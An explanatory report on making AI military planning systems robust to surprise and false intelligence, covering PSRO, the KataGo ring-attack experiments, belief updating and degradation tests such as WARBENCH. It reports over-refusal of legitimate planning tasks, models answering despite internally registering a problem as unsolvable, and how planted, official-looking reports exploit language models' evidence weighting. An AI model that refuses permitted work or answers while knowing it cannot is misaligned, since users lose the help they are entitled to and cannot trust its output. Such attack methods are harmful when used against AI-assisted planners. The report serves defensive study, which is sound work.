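Leagues also need a lot of computing power. AlphaStar's had 12 learning agents, each using 32 specialised chips for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league. A single round took more than 10 days when the exploiters were given as many training steps as those in AlphaStar. With fewer steps, they could hardly keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training went on. A defence programme that cuts training steps in this way could mistake a flawed planner for a robust one, because its exploiters would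 be too weak to find the flaws.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, build the pool of opponents more systematically. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure:

1. Each side starts with one strategy, and the simulator estimates the payoff when they meet.
2. A solver uses the payoffs to decide how often each side should use each strategy in its pool.
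3. Each side trains a new strategy to beat the other side's current mixture.
4. Both new strategies join the pools, the simulator fills in the missing payoffs, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose the brigade starts by attacking north, the enemy starts with its reserve in the south, and this time the simulator includes holding and the unexpected position. The enemy's best reply to the northern attack is the unexpected position, which cuts the mission value from 90 to 10. The brigade's best reply is then to hold, which raises the value to 50. Neither side can do better after that, so the process stops at a plan whose mission value is never below 50. The process found the dangerous position unprompted, but only because the simulator allowed the enemy to go there.

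The payoff table grows quickly. With 50 strategies on each side, it has 2,500 pairings, each of which may need many simulated battles, and in the worst case the process has to go through every strategy in the game. Lanctot and colleagues also found that agents that learn independently overfit to their training opponents, and that the problem gets worse when they can see less of the field. Replies to an equilibrium may also fail in situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches. The researchers limit this by giving every strategy in the pool at least a small chance of appearing, which keeps unusual opponents in the training but does not add any that are missing from the pool.

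### Varying forces, terrain and objectives

A planner can also become too familiar with one battlefield. Developers draw the forces, terrain and objectives at random for each training battle to keep the planner from memorising, for example, that the enemy always comes over the northern bridge. This does little to prepare it for conditions outside the chosen ranges, or for rare combinations within them. If a deception depends on three independent conditions that each occur in 5 per cent of battles, all three occur together in about one battle in 8,000.

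Choosing training battles deliberately can help a system prepare for rare combinations of environment and opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which builds a demanding series of training games by selecting the environment and opponent together. The pairing matters because an infantry force that is harmless on open ground may be dangerous in a forest.

Training should also vary what the planner's own side can do, since an enemy can destroy a bridge and an ally can close its airfields. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents, mostly in small poker games, against an adversary that removed some of their available actions. Targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training. The paper recommends preserving flexibility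 at the decision points that play reaches most often, not just adding options. For example, a brigade with three routes has little flexibility if they all cross the same bridge.

### The Go experiments

The clearest evidence on how self-play fails comes from Go, a board game in which both players see the whole board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could show KataGo's neural network any position and see its response, but had no direct access to its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

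The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary was a poor Go player, and human amateurs could beat it.

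KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. If a planning system failed in the same way, its stated confidence in a recommendation would reassure the commander until it was too late to change the plan.

Two other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

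KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version at low search. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. For one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

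| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions (December 2023 version) | KataGo needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attack positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
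| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside it | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. KataGo also learned to beat each previous adversary in more than 95 per cent of games, but it did not learn to resist this kind of attack in general. Most of the reliable new attacks still used a ring, and human players found the differences between the versions minor. Training the separate adversary also took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

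Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because playing an identical opponent does little to encourage exploration. They suggest that PSRO might help but did not test it in Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test in a different two-player game. The experimenters froze each trained policy and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. League training and PSRO generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. The exploiter still learned to beat every one of them more than half the time. Training against varied opponents therefore seems worthwhile, but developers shouldn't assume that it removes every serious weakness.

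### How far Go resembles war

A Go program should be easier to defend against surprise than a military planning system because the rules are fixed, the simulator is exact, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and KataGo was far better than any human. A military planner has none of these advantages. The ring attack also resembles doctrinal surprise, since the adversary used ordinary pieces and legal moves in a pattern that KataGo had not learned to judge. If a program can't handle such a pattern in Go, a good average score in a combat simulator is weak evidence that a military system could handle one in war.

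The attackers could play against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas an enemy may never obtain a copy of a classified planner. Real battles are also noisier than Go, which should make it harder to steer a planner into one exact mistake. But the expert who won on the public server needed only game records to learn the attack, and he used it against a bot unconnected with the research team. An enemy might likewise practise on a similar commercial system, or study how a staff reacts over several months of fighting. Secrecy probably makes an attack harder, but the planner still needs to be robust.

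The biggest difference may be that a commander can reject a recommendation, whereas KataGo chose every move itself. Amateurs could see through the ring attack, so a competent officer might catch a similar error in a plan, but only if the error is obvious to people and the officer has time to check. If the map is also wrong, a plan to defend the wrong bridge may look sensible.

The Go experiments are strong evidence about unfamiliar tactics, but they do not test technological surprise or bad intelligence. In Go, no piece with unexpected capabilities ever appears, and both players always see the true position.

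### Learning from wargamers and live tests

Nagy proposes to give a recommender a wider range of experience by training it first on professional wargames and then on tests of real equipment. It stores each action as an event, a verb and another event, or EVE: the bridge is intact, the enemy bombs it, the bridge is down. Chains of these units make up a plan. The process has nine stages:

1. Developers automate the movement of game pieces and the judging of clashes, using known performance data.
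2. Users enter the starting situation and the result that would count as success.
3. The recommender finds the best plan against no opposition.
4. It plans again against an enemy who fights back.
5. It repeats stages 2 to 4 from the enemy's side, and each side knows only what its intelligence provides.
6. It replays the game as an umpire with full knowledge, and varies the forces' performance and the quality of their intelligence.
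7. It compares what each side believed with the truth, and counts how often players attacked each element of a plan.
8. Test engineers run its scenarios with real equipment and use the results to correct the performance data.
9. Once the wargamers and the engineers agree that it is ready, commanders use it in operations, and it continues to learn from exercises.

The wargames bring in human opponents who can improvise, and the live tests could catch problems such as the faulty American torpedoes of the Second World War. But wargamers also miss things. Nagy cites Admiral Nimitz, who said that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

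Nagy separates what the enemy destroys from how the enemy destroys it. Each element of a plan, such as a fuel depot or a runway, gets a one if it is available and a zero if it isn't. The recommender switches elements to zero and searches for a plan that still succeeds. It focuses on elements that players seldom attack but whose loss would do the most damage. A program with no data on kamikazes could therefore still prepare for the loss of a carrier's flight deck. In stage 9 the commander receives a standard plan and a resilient one that can survive such a loss.

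This is a sensible way to prepare for some moves that no wargamer thought of, and the results in *When Actions Disappear* support searching for the most damaging losses instead of removing elements at random. But the method covers only elements that someone has marked in the model as possible losses, which may not include an ally's airfields. Some surprises also add something or change how the enemy fights. Setting a single element to zero would not represent the German blitzkrieg, for example. Combinations of losses are another practical problem, because a plan with 1,000 elements has about 166 million possible sets of three losses.

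For anything else, Nagy relies on machine learning to generalise from past games to new ones. The Go experiments are a reason for caution, because KataGo failed to generalise even between slightly different rings. Nagy reports no trial of the nine-stage process. In the supporting cases, Nagy mostly asks whether a trusted recommender could have changed the outcome at Pearl Harbor, at Midway or in Armenia's 2020 war with Azerbaijan. Nagy also says it is not yet known whether enough self-play would reduce the number of surprises. A useful trial would keep some wargamers' moves out of the training data and then measure avoidable loss when an opponent used them.

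### Planners built on language models

Developers of language-model planners usually skip training by play. They start with a model trained to predict text, then either put the mission and doctrine in its prompt or fine-tune it (train it further) on chosen examples. COA-GPT was an early example of the prompting approach. Both approaches produce a model that was trained on text about many battles but was never adjusted after losing one.

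That background has some advantages when the enemy does something new. The model's training text probably covers kamikazes, blitzkrieg and many other surprises that a combat simulator leaves out, so it may suggest an enemy move that no developer coded. Staff can also describe a new enemy tactic in the prompt within minutes, whereas a planner that learned by play might need retraining. But a model that can describe a tactic may still recommend a poor reply to it, and fine-tuning on plans that follow doctrine may bias it toward predicting that the enemy will follow doctrine too. An enemy with access to the same base model and published doctrine could also use them to predict the system's recommendations and plan around them. This would give the enemy something close to the access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo.

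Newer designs combine language models with other methods. In the 2026 architecture from Park and colleagues, a language model interprets the operational plan during mission analysis, and separate wargaming models, suited to units of different sizes, help develop the courses of action. The wargaming could compensate for a language model's lack of practice, but only if the simulated enemy can adapt. That cannot be assumed, since the enemy in the Swedish generator of 2025 still follows fixed routes. Park and colleagues note that public evaluations of complete course-of-action systems remain limited, so there is little evidence on how well any of them handles an adaptive opponent.

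Language models could also play the enemy during training. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which language models took the roles of opposing national leaders in simulated crises and responded to each other's moves. A similar model could generate unusual attacks for a planner to practise against, but the simulator would need rules for each attack before the planner could learn from it. If the model generates an attack across a river on commandeered barges, for example, someone has to add barges, crossing times and the risk of sinking to the simulator.

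## Training a system to handle missing, late and false reports

Even a planner trained against many opponents will defend the wrong bridge if it treats a false map as fact. To avoid this, developers can make it keep a belief, which is a list of possible situations with a probability for each, and choose the plan with the best expected result.

### Updating a belief

The standard mathematical model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a decision-maker who cannot see the true situation. At each step the decision-maker acts, the situation changes, and a report arrives that depends on the new situation but may be wrong. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the current one and the action, so a belief about the present contains everything useful from past reports. After action a and report o, the new belief b′ in a situation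 s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum moves the old belief b forward in time. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to situations in which the report would have been likely. The sign ∝ means that the results are finally scaled to add up to 1. The best policy may include actions such as scouting, which are useful only for the information they bring.

Suppose the enemy's reserve is equally likely to be in the north or the south and does not move. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time reports it in the south. The weight for south is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and for north 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the belief in south becomes 0.90. A matching report from a second, equally reliable and independent source raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the second report only repeats the first, the belief stays at 0.90. A commander who wants 95 per cent confidence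 before attacking would attack on two independent reports but wait if the second were a repeat, although the screen shows two matching reports in both cases.

If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the enemy controls the source's channel and makes it report "south" regardless of the truth, a "south" report has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93 if the reserve is in the south, and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37 if it is in the north. The belief in south is then 0.93 / 1.30, or about 0.72. After ten "south" reports in a row it falls to about 0.64, because an honest source with a 10 per cent error rate would probably have made at least one error. A single "north" report from the same channel deserves full weight and gives a belief of 0.90 in north, since only an honest channel could have sent it.

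A cleverer enemy might use the channel to report the opposite of the truth. One "south" report then gives a belief in the south of only 0.63, and if the chance of enemy control is above about 44 per cent, the report becomes evidence for the north. No formula can supply that chance, but developers can at least train the planner over a range of values so that it doesn't learn to rely on one guess.

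Exact updating works only for small problems. If an enemy force had as many possible placements as the platoons in the Swedish planner, the list would be far too long to update. Developers therefore track a sample of likely situations, or train a neural network with a memory that learns to summarize past reports. Sampling is particularly risky under surprise, because no later report can raise the probability of a situation that starts at zero. The list should always keep some probability for "somewhere else".

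### Training with missing and late reports

The simplest way to prepare a system for missing data is to remove data during training. Sensor dropout blanks some sensors at random in each training example, so the model cannot learn to depend on any one of them. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested this on software that detects earthquakes and machine faults from eight sensor channels, each with a 20 per cent chance of being blanked in training. The score was the probability that the software rates a real event above a non-event, so guessing would score 0.5. With four of the eight sensors missing, dropout training raised the score from 0.741 to 0.982, with no measurable reduction on complete data. With seven missing, the software trained with dropout scored only 0.586.

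A system that passes a test with missing data may still fail one with noisy data. Two simpler networks with the same dropout training coped well with missing sensors but did no better than guessing under heavy noise, while Kurosawa's own larger network still scored 0.899. The study is a single-author preprint on a task far easier than planning, so its exact figures are unlikely to carry over.

Research on driving has produced similar results. In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a detector that combines cameras with lidar, a laser range-finder. They removed the cameras in a third of training examples and the lidar in another third. The detector scored 71.2 on a standard precision measure with both sensors, 63.6 without cameras and 42.5 without lidar. Four rival systems that scored between 66.9 and 71.0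 on complete data scored zero without lidar, even though their cameras still worked.

The detector has separate routes for camera data, lidar data and both together, and a learned component chooses a route for each object. When the researchers instead took the answer from the route with the highest confidence, the score on complete data fell to 33.4, because the routes' confidence figures were not on a common scale. A staff that chooses between several models' advice by comparing their confidence figures could make the same mistake.

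A corrupted sensor can be worse than a missing one because its errors may spoil the good data in a fusion model. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a model that estimates each sensor's reliability and gives unreliable images less weight. The model lost 1.2 points under sensor failures, while a strong competing model lost about 5. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) compared detectors with and without all their sensors and found that robustness can also reduce peak accuracy somewhat. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) found that combining dropout, varied training data and better fusion helped consistently, while individual measures did not.

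*ReSPEC* (2026) notes that researchers have also used sensor dropout in reinforcement learning, so developers could train a planner this way. But an enemy does not disable sensors at random. If four sensors watch the southern bank and each drops out independently 20 per cent of the time, all four drop out together in only one training example in 625. Performance can also depend heavily on which sensors remain. *ModTrack* (2026) tested a tracking system on every subset of seven cameras, and the spread in one score across subsets grew from 2.9 points with six cameras to 15.7 with three. During training, military developers should therefore remove all the sensors in a sector, on a radio link or of a given type together.

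Random dropout also wrongly trains the system to treat silence as uninformative. Suppose attacks in the north and south are equally likely, and the enemy is four times as likely to jam the sector it is about to attack as the other one. Silence in the south should then raise the probability of a southern attack from 0.50 to 0.80. A planner can learn this only if the simulated opponent decides what to jam and then attacks accordingly.

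For late reports, the training software can delay some messages and deliver them out of order. Each message needs two time stamps, one for the observation and one for its arrival, so the planner can calculate the information's age. The belief formula then adjusts for the delay. If the reserve has a 10 per cent chance of switching sides each hour, a belief of 0.90 falls to 0.82 after one hour and 0.66 after four. A planner that uses only the arrival time would keep its belief at 0.90. The driving and earthquake tests did not include delays, so they are weaker evidence for this part of the training.

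### Weighing sources and tracing their origins

When there are two possible answers, a report from a source that is right with probability r should multiply the odds of the answer it gives by r / (1 − r). *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses a more general form of this rule as its standard of rational updating. A 90 per cent source multiplies the odds by 9, and an 80 per cent source by 4. Starting from even odds, if the 90 per cent source puts the reserve in the south and the 80 per cent source puts it in the north, the odds for south are 9 to 4, a probability of 0.69.

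Now suppose the first source is the one with the suspect channel. Its report multiplies the odds by only about 2.5, and the probability of the southern location drops to 0.39. The same two reports now favour the north, and the conflict between them raises the chance that the enemy controls the channel from 30 to 62 per cent. A good fusion system keeps both locations, along with the uncertainty about the source, instead of averaging the locations or picking one thread of the reports. Language models picked one thread in the WARBENCH benchmark.

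Language models depart from the rational rule in ways an enemy could exploit. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, with problems from arithmetic to genetics. The models were more easily persuaded by a wrong answer that they already found plausible. They also gave an answer more or less weight depending on its claimed origin, although nothing authenticated the claim. In one set of logic problems, models correctly rejected suggested answers when asked to check them, then adopted 93 to 100 per cent of those rejected answers anyway. A false report should therefore work best when it fits the system's expectations and carries an official-looking label. Asking the model to check the report may not help unless other software ensures that the final recommendation follows the result of the check.

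Tracing reports to their origins guards against mistaking repeated reports for independent ones. Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, warns that a single AI system can run thousands of fake social media accounts and produce false satellite images, and argues for feeding military AI structured first-hand observations from people in the field. Decoys can fool scouts too, but scouts provide a separate origin. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, want Brazilian systems to show the chain of evidence behind each threat estimate and accept commands only from authenticated sources. Nobody has yet built the proposed system. Even a perfect chain of evidence would prove only where a report came from, and the report could still mislead if, for example, a friendly drone had photographed a decoy.

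Many reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two analysts may study the same blurred image and make separate mistakes. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have correlation ρ are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether language models could account for dependence between reports. Each problem had two sources with three reports each, and every report was right 65 per cent of the time. They varied how strongly a source's reports depended on one another and told the models the exact figures. The answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost always within 0.001 of the correct probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical reports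 from one source almost as if they were three separate pieces of evidence.

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were true copies, but it made Opus and Sol worse when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The added error was about a third as large as the error that the evidence made unavoidable. Software should therefore record how reports depend on one another, because a blanket rule can't capture this. In a real campaign, nobody knows the exact dependence. When Shao and colleagues replaced the figures with verbal descriptions, Opus matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 problems, and Sol in only 435.

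Engineers can use cautious fusion rules when they don't know how much the sources depend on each other. Covariance intersection, for example, combines position estimates without making the result more precise than the worst possible overlap between sources would justify. The system will therefore be underconfident when the sources are independent.

### Confidence that matches the evidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures the error in a set of probabilities. For each forecast, the evaluator subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and squares the result, then averages over all forecasts. Lower is better. If the evidence supports a probability b and the system states q, the expected score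 is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after considering the evidence, and the second is the system's own error. They resemble the split between missing information and avoidable loss. In the example with two copied reports, b is 0.90. A system that counts the reports as independent outputs 0.99 and scores 0.09 + 0.0081, of which better software could remove only the 0.0081.

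Calibration is not enough, because a system that ignores every report and always states the long-run frequency of southern positions would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A system's confidence must also rise and fall with the evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested this by giving language models the same question with different parts of the evidence removed. Some questions needed three paragraphs and were almost impossible to answer without the last. Given only the first two, a model treated the extra text as extra knowledge. Its confidence that it could answer was 0.71, but it succeeded 6 per cent of the time.

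The researchers then trained the models on these incomplete cases. For each version of a question, they sampled ten answers and trained the model's confidence to match the fraction that were right. Confidence in the two-paragraph case fell to 0.16. Across four models and three sets of questions, the training cut Brier scores by 20 to 60 per cent. Training only on complete evidence gave worse results on every measure, which is a good reason to include gaps in the training data.

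Developers could apply the method by replaying recorded exercises, where the enemy's true position is known afterwards, with different reports removed each time. But Li and colleagues studied medical and general-knowledge questions, using evidence that was incomplete but never deliberately false. A model trained with their method could learn to detect a missing report and still assign full confidence to a planted one.

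### Shortlists and alarms

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist with a guaranteed chance of containing the true answer. Suppose developers have 99 past exercises in which they learned the reserve's true position. For each exercise, they subtract the probability the model gave to that position from 1, then sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage, they take the 90th result. If it is 0.80, the shortlist in a new case contains every position with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives south a probability of 0.90, the shortlist contains only south. If it gives south 0.72, the other position has a probability of 0.28 and is also included.

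The shortlist will contain the truth at least 90 per cent of the time, even if the model is poor, provided that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. An enemy can break this assumption by changing its behaviour after the exercises, or by planting reports until the model's score for the true position falls below 0.20. Adding recent battles to the calibration data helps when the enemy changes gradually, but not when it saves a deception for its main attack, because there are no earlier examples to add. The guarantee is also only an average, so a system can meet the 90 per cent target and still miss every surprise if surprises are rare enough.

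Out-of-distribution detection is meant to warn the user when an input is unlike the training data. The software might measure how far a new image is from the nearest training examples and raise an alarm if that distance passes a set limit. This can catch an unfamiliar vehicle or a strange pattern of jamming. It is much less useful against good decoys, which the enemy builds to look ordinary, or against familiar units that make an unexpected move.

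False alarms further limit the usefulness of detecting unusual reports. If 2 per cent of reports are truly unusual, and a detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, only about 28 per cent of its alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore a better reason to seek another source than to discard the report.

### When the system should decline to advise

The software needs a way to abstain that is separate from giving a low score. Abstaining means declining to recommend, or asking for more information, when the basis for advice is too weak. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes models that judge from camera images whether a robot is making progress. In one test format, most models reported progress even when no camera showed the task.

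Language models often answer when they should abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that had no proper answer, including maths problems with essential facts removed. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but they suggest that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at recognising those it can't solve. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often registered internally that a problem had no solution but answered anyway.

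When evidence seems contradictory, models can abstain too often or too rarely. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), they abstained too often when people found the evidence sufficient. When the evidence truly conflicted, people declined to answer in about 98 per cent of cases, but no model did so in more than 82 per cent. Deception is even harder to handle. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention depended on a model's confidence and that whether its answer was right had no separate effect, so a planted report that makes a model confident will also stop it from abstaining.

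A very high confidence threshold can make the system abstain when its advice would still be useful. In the brigade's table, attacking north scores 90 if the reserve is in the south and 20 if it is in the north, while holding scores 55 either way. With a belief of 0.90 that the reserve is in the south, attacking averages 83. A system with a threshold of 0.95 would abstain, and if the brigade then held its line, its average score would be 28 points lower. Even with the suspect channel and a belief of 0.72, holding would average about 15 points less than attacking.

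If those are the only two positions, attacking is better than holding when south is more likely than north. Allowing a 15 per cent chance that the reserve is somewhere unexpected raises the required odds of south over north to about 60 to 40, still far below 95 per cent. A high threshold makes sense when a mistake would be disastrous. With only two positions, if the commander valued an attack into the reserve at −500 instead of 20, attacking would be better than holding only if the probability of south were above about 0.94. The threshold should therefore depend on the mission values and on what the staff would do without advice. They would have the same bad reports as the software, and usually less time than if they had started planning by hand.

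Developers should also report how often a system abstains, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends. A system that is right in 85 per cent of its answers could be declining 5 per cent of requests or 40 per cent. Out of 100 requests, it would give about 81 good answers and 14 bad ones in the first case, and 51 good and 9 bad in the second. The higher abstention rate avoids five bad answers but loses 30 good ones. Results from Li and colleagues show that even after training, accuracy can fall sharply as a model answers more questions. On medical exam questions, their model was right 99.1 per cent of the time when it answered only the tenth of questions on which its confidence was highest, and 74 per cent when it answered half.

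## Testing with missing, contradictory and planted intelligence

A system trained on gaps and false reports may still handle new ones badly, and degradation testing measures how badly. Testers damage the inputs to a set of scenarios by known amounts, then plot a degradation curve, which shows the quality of the system's recommendations against the amount of damage.

### Running the test

The testers first freeze the scenarios, the software version, the wording of each request and the scoring rule, and they keep the scenarios away from the developer. If any of these changed between the clean run and the damaged one, nobody could tell whether the damage had caused a lower score. Using the same scenarios for both runs also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. If each run used a different set of 136 scenarios, the difference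 in average score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Using the same set for both runs would reduce that to about 1.1 points if a scenario's clean and damaged scores had a correlation of 0.8.

The testers then damage one input at a time. When they remove reports, each higher level of damage should remove everything the lower levels removed and more. Otherwise performance may improve at a higher level simply because a vital report has come back. To make a report late, they delay its arrival but keep its original observation time. They create a contradiction by adding a false report alongside a true one, and a deception by replacing the true report with a false one. A system has some chance of noticing the contradiction, but it may have no way to detect the deception.

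The next tests combine these faults, because their effects may not simply add up. If missing reports alone lower the score by 5 points, planted reports alone lower it by 8, and the two together lower it by 25, then the separate effects account for 13 points and the combination adds the other 12. At the river, planted reports from the northern woods do more harm when jamming has removed the southern reports that would have contradicted them.

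Results in each condition depend partly on chance. The testers may happen to remove a vital report or a useless one, and a language model may answer the same request differently each time. Testers should therefore choose several random sets of reports to remove and run the system several times with each set missing. A hundred runs with the same set missing would measure performance precisely, but only for that set.

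Finally, the testers compare the curve with the best decision possible on the same inputs. The brigade that must choose between attacking north, attacking south and holding can average 66.05 points with its drone's reports and 54.25 without them. Suppose a system uses the reports correctly but attacks north whenever one is missing:

| Drone reports missing | Best possible average | System's average | Avoidable loss |
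|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.05 | 66.05 | 0 |
| 20% | 63.69 | 62.84 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 61.33 | 59.63 | 1.70 |
| 60% | 58.97 | 56.42 | 2.55 |
| 80% | 56.61 | 53.21 | 3.40 |
| 100% | 54.25 | 50.00 | 4.25 |

When 60 per cent of the reports are missing, the system's score falls by 9.63 points, but no adviser could have avoided losing 7.08 of those points.

In a realistic scenario, nobody can calculate the second column exactly. Testers can estimate it by giving the damaged reports to a slow planner that uses the simulator's true probabilities, and to several systems and human staffs. The best average that any of them achieves is a minimum estimate of what was possible.

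### Random loss and loss the enemy chooses

The percentage of missing reports means little unless the testers also state why the reports are missing. If random faults silence the drone in 45 per cent of battles, the best possible average is 60.74. Now suppose the enemy jams the drone whenever it has its own reserve in the south, which also happens in 45 per cent of battles. A system that treats the silence as a random fault will hold its line each time, and its average will drop to 55.70, about twice the loss that random faults cause.

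A planner that recognised the pattern would attack north whenever the drone went silent and south whenever a report arrived, whatever the report said. It would average 78.50, more than the brigade could achieve with a drone that always worked, because the jamming reveals the reserve's position more reliably than the drone does. An enemy that noticed this would start jamming at other times too, so the advantage might not last. The 22.80-point gap between the two systems counts as avoidable loss only if the software had a way to learn the pattern, such as records of earlier battles.

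Testers should therefore test the system with random loss of reports, loss that follows a fixed enemy habit, and the most damaging loss they can find. They can't find the worst case by trying every combination, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove 20 reports from 100. A step-by-step search removes the report whose loss does the most damage, then repeats this with the remaining reports until 20 are gone, which takes only 1,810 runs. It can miss pairs of reports that back each other up, since removing either one alone does no harm. The search should also keep to losses that an enemy could cause. Jamming can cut a radio link or blind the sensors in a sector, but it can't delete a single sentence from a staff summary.

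### WARBENCH

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a degradation test on nine language models, using 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They took single engagements from longer wars, such as the 1945 Handan campaign in the Chinese Civil War, and replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with general descriptions. They also discarded scenarios that models appeared to remember, although their more rigorous memory check worked only on open models, whose internal probabilities they could read. In just over half the scenarios, one side is more than three times as strong as the other.

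The researchers tested the nine models in January and February 2026. Three were commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers asked each model for a plan in every scenario, but every model refused at least once, and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the time. Three language models then graded each plan out of ten, with up to three points for choosing targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. The researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

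The researchers then removed 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, removing the same sentences for every model. In a separate test, they replaced the same shares of tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictory reports did more harm, lowering its score to 0.48 at 40 per cent. The small model Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 under the same contradictions.

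A headquarters that loses its link to a data centre may have only small models to run. These are slow on field hardware, averaging 27 to 31 seconds per plan on a gaming laptop. Compressing them to a quarter of their usual numerical precision cut this to between 17 and 20 seconds but lowered their scores, in the worst case from 0.22 to 0.12. An enemy that jams a headquarters may therefore damage its reports and force it onto a weaker model at the same time. WARBENCH tested compression and damaged reports separately, so the combined effect could be worse than either result.

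Li and colleagues attribute the steep fall beyond 40 per cent to "heuristic simplification". When the text no longer mentioned terrain or nearby civilians but gave troop numbers, the models often based their decisions only on a comparison of those numbers. They didn't consistently choose cautious plans or request the missing facts. When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict.

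### Why the scores fell

A model that compares troop numbers may be making a mistake or using the only evidence left. The description of heuristic simplification comes from reading the models' answers, so it needs a direct test. Testers could remove the terrain information, change only the troop numbers and see whether the plan changes. They could then tell the model that the terrain is unknown. If the warning alone produces a better plan, the model had failed to account for a gap it could have detected.

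The scoring rule also makes some of the drop in scores inevitable. A plan earns full marks for its targets only if it identifies every priority target, which nobody can do reliably once the sentence describing one has been removed. The rule gives no marks for asking a question or declining to recommend a plan, and the published example prompt is an instruction to draft a detailed, specific plan. The researchers criticise models for failing to ask for clarification, but a model that asked would probably have scored worse.

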